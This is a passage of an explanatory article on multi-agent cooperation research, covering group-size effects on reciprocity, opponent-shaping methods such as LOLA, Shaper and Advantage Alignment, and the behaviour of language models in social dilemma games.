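|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that nobody slips in a round** | 98.0% | 93.2% | 85.1% |
| **Average round of the first slip** | 50 | 15 | 7 |
| **Chance of 50 rounds without a slip** | 37% | 3% | 0.03% |

Sixteen players would each have to slip only about once in 800 rounds for their cooperation to last as long as the pair's.

False alarms increase even faster with group size. If every player judges every other player, *N* players make *N*(*N* − 1) judgements per round, which is 2 for a pair, 42 for seven players and 240 for sixteen. If players mistake a contribution for a defection in one judgement out of a thousand, the first false alarm comes, on average, after about 500 rounds for the pair, 24 for the seven players and 5 for the sixteen.

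### Forgiveness and targeted punishment

These numbers depend on a very harsh rule. If the group stops contributing for only five rounds after a slip, a pair spends 91% of its rounds outside suspensions, while seven players spend 75% and sixteen players spend 57%. If it stops for only one round, the figures are 98%, 94% and 87%.

A loss in a single later round can be enough to deter free riding. In the five-player example, a free rider gains 1 point and then loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. Contributing is therefore the better choice when the chance of another round is at least one third, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat in the two-player game.

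Punishing only the player who slipped helps large groups even more. If that player sits out five rounds while the others continue, each player takes part in about 100 of every 105 rounds, or 95%, whether the group has seven members or sixteen.

Hughes and colleagues' beam allows this kind of punishment, and so does refusing to deal with a contract breaker, as some of Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy agents did. A shared reputation could also help, because players could respond to defections they hadn't witnessed, although false accusations would spread too. RICE-N's binding agreements go further by preventing regions from breaking them.

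So a large group can still cooperate, but it often needs methods that a pair doesn't. An agent trained only in two-player games has had no reason to learn whom to blame or how to punish one player without hurting the others.

### Learning that anticipates a partner's learning

Researchers can transfer the learning method that produced a strategy such as tit-for-tat, rather than the strategy itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents usually end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, partly because each treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent considers how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns.

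Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be their expected returns. An ordinary agent adjusts θ₁ to increase *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts it to increase

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change the partner is about to make to its own policy in order to increase *V*₂. This change depends on θ₁. If the agent always cooperates, its partner learns to defect. If the agent cooperates only with cooperators, its partner learns to cooperate, and the agent benefits. A selfish LOLA agent therefore has a reason to reciprocate.

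Foerster and colleagues first used very simple policies with five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81% of cases when they could calculate their returns exactly, and in 66% when they had to estimate them from play. Ordinary learners did so in about 20% of cases in both conditions.

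Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 per round, and mutual defection gave each −2. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −1.04, while two ordinary learners averaged −1.99. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54, so both did better than ordinary learners playing each other.

The researchers then moved to Coin Game, a small grid with the same scoring as Melting Pot's Coins, where players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while ordinary learners ignored colour. However, the LOLA agents could read each other's neural network parameters. When they had to infer those parameters from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%. Each agent also played with the partner it had trained with, so the experiment doesn't show how it would play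 with a new one.

LOLA can fail in the same game if the agent's strategy is represented differently. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) replaced the five probabilities with a neural network, and LOLA agents often learned to defect unconditionally in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two networks can behave identically but have different weights, and LOLA may then change their behaviour in very different ways. Zhao and colleagues' version, POLA, limits how much each update changes the agent's behaviour rather than its weights, and it learned reciprocity more reliably.

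LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to influence the other's learning without adapting to the other's influence.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) presents a later method in which agents base their actions on long histories of play. These histories contain evidence of how their partners have been learning, so the agents don't need to calculate a partner's next update. The agents cooperated in standard social dilemmas and in a harder environment where they had to coordinate over a series of actions.

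### Adding players and adding a map

Two studies of an agent called Shaper help separate the effect of adding players from the effect of adding a map. Shaper plays a long series of episodes with a partner that learns after each one. It remembers the whole series and is trained at the end on its total reward, so it can learn to influence its partner's future behaviour without access to the partner's network.

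In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) kept the payoff tables but used three to five players. In every three-player game, a single Shaper exploited the ordinary learners it played with. In larger groups, it did this less consistently, and its presence raised the group's total reward less. It had particular trouble in the Stag Hunt and a tragedy of the commons, where most players have to cooperate before anyone benefits.

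The share of players who must cooperate matters as well as the number of players. In the tragedy of the commons, the group needed three cooperators whether it had four members or five. Players choosing at random would reach that number 31% of the time in the group of four and 50% of the time in the group of five, so the larger group was more likely to discover the benefit of cooperating by chance.

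Adding more Shapers did not always help either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, total reward was highest when about a third of the players were Shapers, because Shapers exploited the other players too heavily when they were in the majority. In the Stag Hunt and the tragedy of the commons, two Shapers in a group of three coordinated, one cooperating and the other defecting, but Shapers failed to coordinate in larger groups.

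*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) instead kept two players and added a map, using a version of Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix. Trained agents were tested with new partners that learned from scratch during the test. M-FOS is an earlier method of influencing a partner's learning. The table gives the first agent's average reward, then its partner's.

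| Agents | Payoff table, per round | Map, per episode |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper and a new learner** | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| **M-FOS and a new learner** | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| **Two ordinary learners trained together** | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |

With LOLA's payoffs, a player that always defects against one that always cooperates gets 0, and its partner gets −3. Shaper came close to these scores in the game without a map, so it had learned to exploit its partner. On the map, however, both players earned about four times as much as two ordinary learners.

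Shaper achieved this with a strategy that isn't possible in a payoff table. Early in a series, it picked up almost all the items, especially those that represent defection. That left its partner with mostly cooperative items. The partner got rewards for using them and learned to keep collecting them. The learning method carried over to the larger game, but the strategy it found in the smaller one did not.

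A high score in Coin Game, where LOLA had done well, doesn't necessarily mean that an agent can remember and return favours. Khan and colleagues found that an agent with no memory of past moves did about as well there as Shaper, because the positions of the players and coins often show who has just defected. Some agents also learned to take every coin before a new partner could reach one, which stopped the partner from learning.

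### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, tested a related method in both two-player games and the open version of Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, which has seven players. The method uses an action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the result is for a player than its average expected result in that situation. Ordinary learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that have a positive advantage for itself. Advantage Alignment also considers the partner:

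adjusted advantage = *A*₁ + β × γ × *S* × *A*₂

*A*₁ and *A*₂ are the current advantages of the agent and its partner. *S* is the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with older ones counting for less. β is the weight on the additional term, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1.

Suppose β and γ are both 1, and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If the agent has done well so far, with *S* = 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and the agent becomes more likely to help. If it has done badly, with *S* = −2, the adjusted advantage is −1 − 2 × 3 = −7, and it becomes less likely to help.

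Agents trained this way played much like tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In Coin Game, they cooperated with one another and with unconditional cooperators, and players that always defected couldn't exploit them.

For games with more players, the formula replaces *A*₂ with the sum of all the other players' advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the same extension. But *S* is still a single number, so it doesn't show who was responsible for the agent's good or bad results.

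Suppose one neighbour has stripped an agent's patch of apples, leaving the agent with *S* = −2. An action that makes this neighbour lose 3 points adds −2 × −3 = 6 to the adjusted advantage, and so does one that makes an innocent neighbour lose 3 points. The agent can still learn to punish the neighbour responsible, but only if doing so improves its own reward, for example by protecting the apples that are left.

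### What changed in the orchard

To adapt Advantage Alignment to Commons Harvest, Duque and colleagues combined it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and used a transformer network to process recent observations. They also trained five copies of the current agent alongside two earlier versions of it, to make it less dependent on one kind of partner. The method also needs access to the other players' rewards, which Melting Pot allows during training.

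In the test, five copies of an agent shared the orchard with two of Melting Pot's held-out background agents, which harvest greedily. On a scale where a random agent scores 0, the best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.78 in one scenario and 1.48 in the other. The best of the other methods scored 1.15 and 0.94.

These scores are good evidence that a learning method developed in small two-player games can help in a larger world with unfamiliar partners. The size of the advantage is less certain because Duque and colleagues tested the best of ten training runs, while the published Melting Pot baselines came from three runs each. The test also covered only two scenarios in one game, and the training mix of five current and two older agents closely matched the test mix.

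The agents' behaviour depended heavily on β.

| Weight β | Behaviour in the orchard |
|---|---|
| **0.5** | Most runs learned to eat apples as fast as possible |
| **1** | Agents guarded their own patches and harvested with moderate restraint |
| **2** | Most runs learned to move between patches and leave some apples to regrow |

The agents with β = 2 earned the most as a group, but greedy agents exploited them, and they did badly in the test. This resembles what happened to the prosocial agents in the 2021 Melting Pot experiments. The agents that guarded their patches got the best test scores.

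Guarding a patch turns part of a shared orchard into private property, which reduces the need to cooperate with strangers. This isn't much like tit-for-tat, and it means the high score is evidence of restraint combined with good defence. The agents also couldn't influence anyone's learning during the test, because Melting Pot's background agents have fixed policies. Shaper's partners on the map were still learning during the test, but they were all ordinary learners. Neither experiment tested an agent with partners that were both still learning and trained by a very different method.

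### Language models in small and large games

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies Advantage Alignment to language models in small social dilemmas, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It aims to train models to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. Success in those games would not show that the models could do the same on a map with more players.

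Comparing results from different papers can't show whether cooperation in small games carries over to larger ones, because the model, the prompt and the game usually all change at once. For example, in Huynh and colleagues' game, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its contributions in response to the risk of catastrophe more than the other models did, but teams of GPT-6-Luna agents drifted towards free riding in OpenCleanup. This could mean that good judgement in a small game doesn't carry over, but the models were different versions and received different instructions and different information about the other players.

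Wording alone can have a large effect. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier research in which how much a game's description mattered, relative to its payoffs, varied by model. They also mention evidence that repeating a game does less to sustain cooperation when the players differ.

Guo and colleagues' mixed teams allow a somewhat better comparison, since the same five models played both OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river for its teammates but gave up on preserving the orchard. Both games are large, so this doesn't measure transfer from a small one, but it suggests that a model's behaviour in one social dilemma can poorly predict its behaviour in another, even with the same partners.

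A more direct experiment would use four versions of one game: a payoff table and a map, each with two players and with seven. The model, its instructions and its memory would stay the same. If cooperation fell when the table game went from two players to seven, the number of players would be the likely cause. If it fell when the two-player game moved from the table to a map, the likely causes would be navigation and limited information. If it fell only in the seven-player map game, that would suggest that these difficulties reinforce each other.

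### Three ways cooperation can fail

An agent can score badly in a larger game because it never found a way to cooperate, because it cooperates but is easy to exploit, or because its way of cooperating does not fit its partner's. Testing it with different partners can help tell these causes apart.

| Problem | With its training partners | With known defectors | With agents that cooperate among themselves but trained separately |
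|---|---|---|---|
| **Never found cooperation** | Low scores | Usually low scores | Usually low scores |
| **Is easy to exploit** | High scores | Low scores, while the defectors do well | Often high scores |
| **Has an incompatible convention** | High scores | Depends on how well it defends itself | Low scores for both sides |

When an agent does badly even with its training partners, researchers can retrain the group on a shared reward, which removes any conflict of interest. If the agents still fail, they probably can't navigate the world or coordinate their actions. If they now succeed, the original problem was more likely their incentives. Clean Up is an example, since selfish agents earned nothing together but prosocial versions learned to clean.

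Guo and colleagues also tracked what the agents knew in OpenCleanup. By the end of the second trial, the agents had discovered nearly all the cleaning tools they would ever learn. Several models cleaned less after that, and it is unlikely that they did so because they had forgotten the right tools or never found them.

Duque and colleagues' version of the Negotiation Game shows how cooperative agents can be exploited. Two agents bid for items, each worth 5 points to one agent and 1 point to the other. Both do well if they leave each item to the agent that values it more. PPO agents trained on their combined reward learned to do this, but they kept giving way instead of retaliating when ordinary PPO agents bid high for everything. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and defended themselves against a player that always bid high.

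Researchers can look for incompatible conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs. Bakhtin and colleagues did this with DORA, and one agent did badly among six from another run. Low scores for both sides don't prove that their conventions are incompatible, because two agents that each try to exploit the other could also score low.

In Khan and colleagues' tests on the map, two Shapers earned about 16 points each, as did two M-FOS agents, but a Shaper and an M-FOS agent playing together earned only 7 and 5. On their own, those scores fit either explanation. But new learners earned 21.5 points with Shaper and 23.9 with M-FOS, nearly as much as the trained agents themselves, or more. A partner that had time to adapt could therefore do well with either agent, which makes incompatible conventions the more likely explanation.
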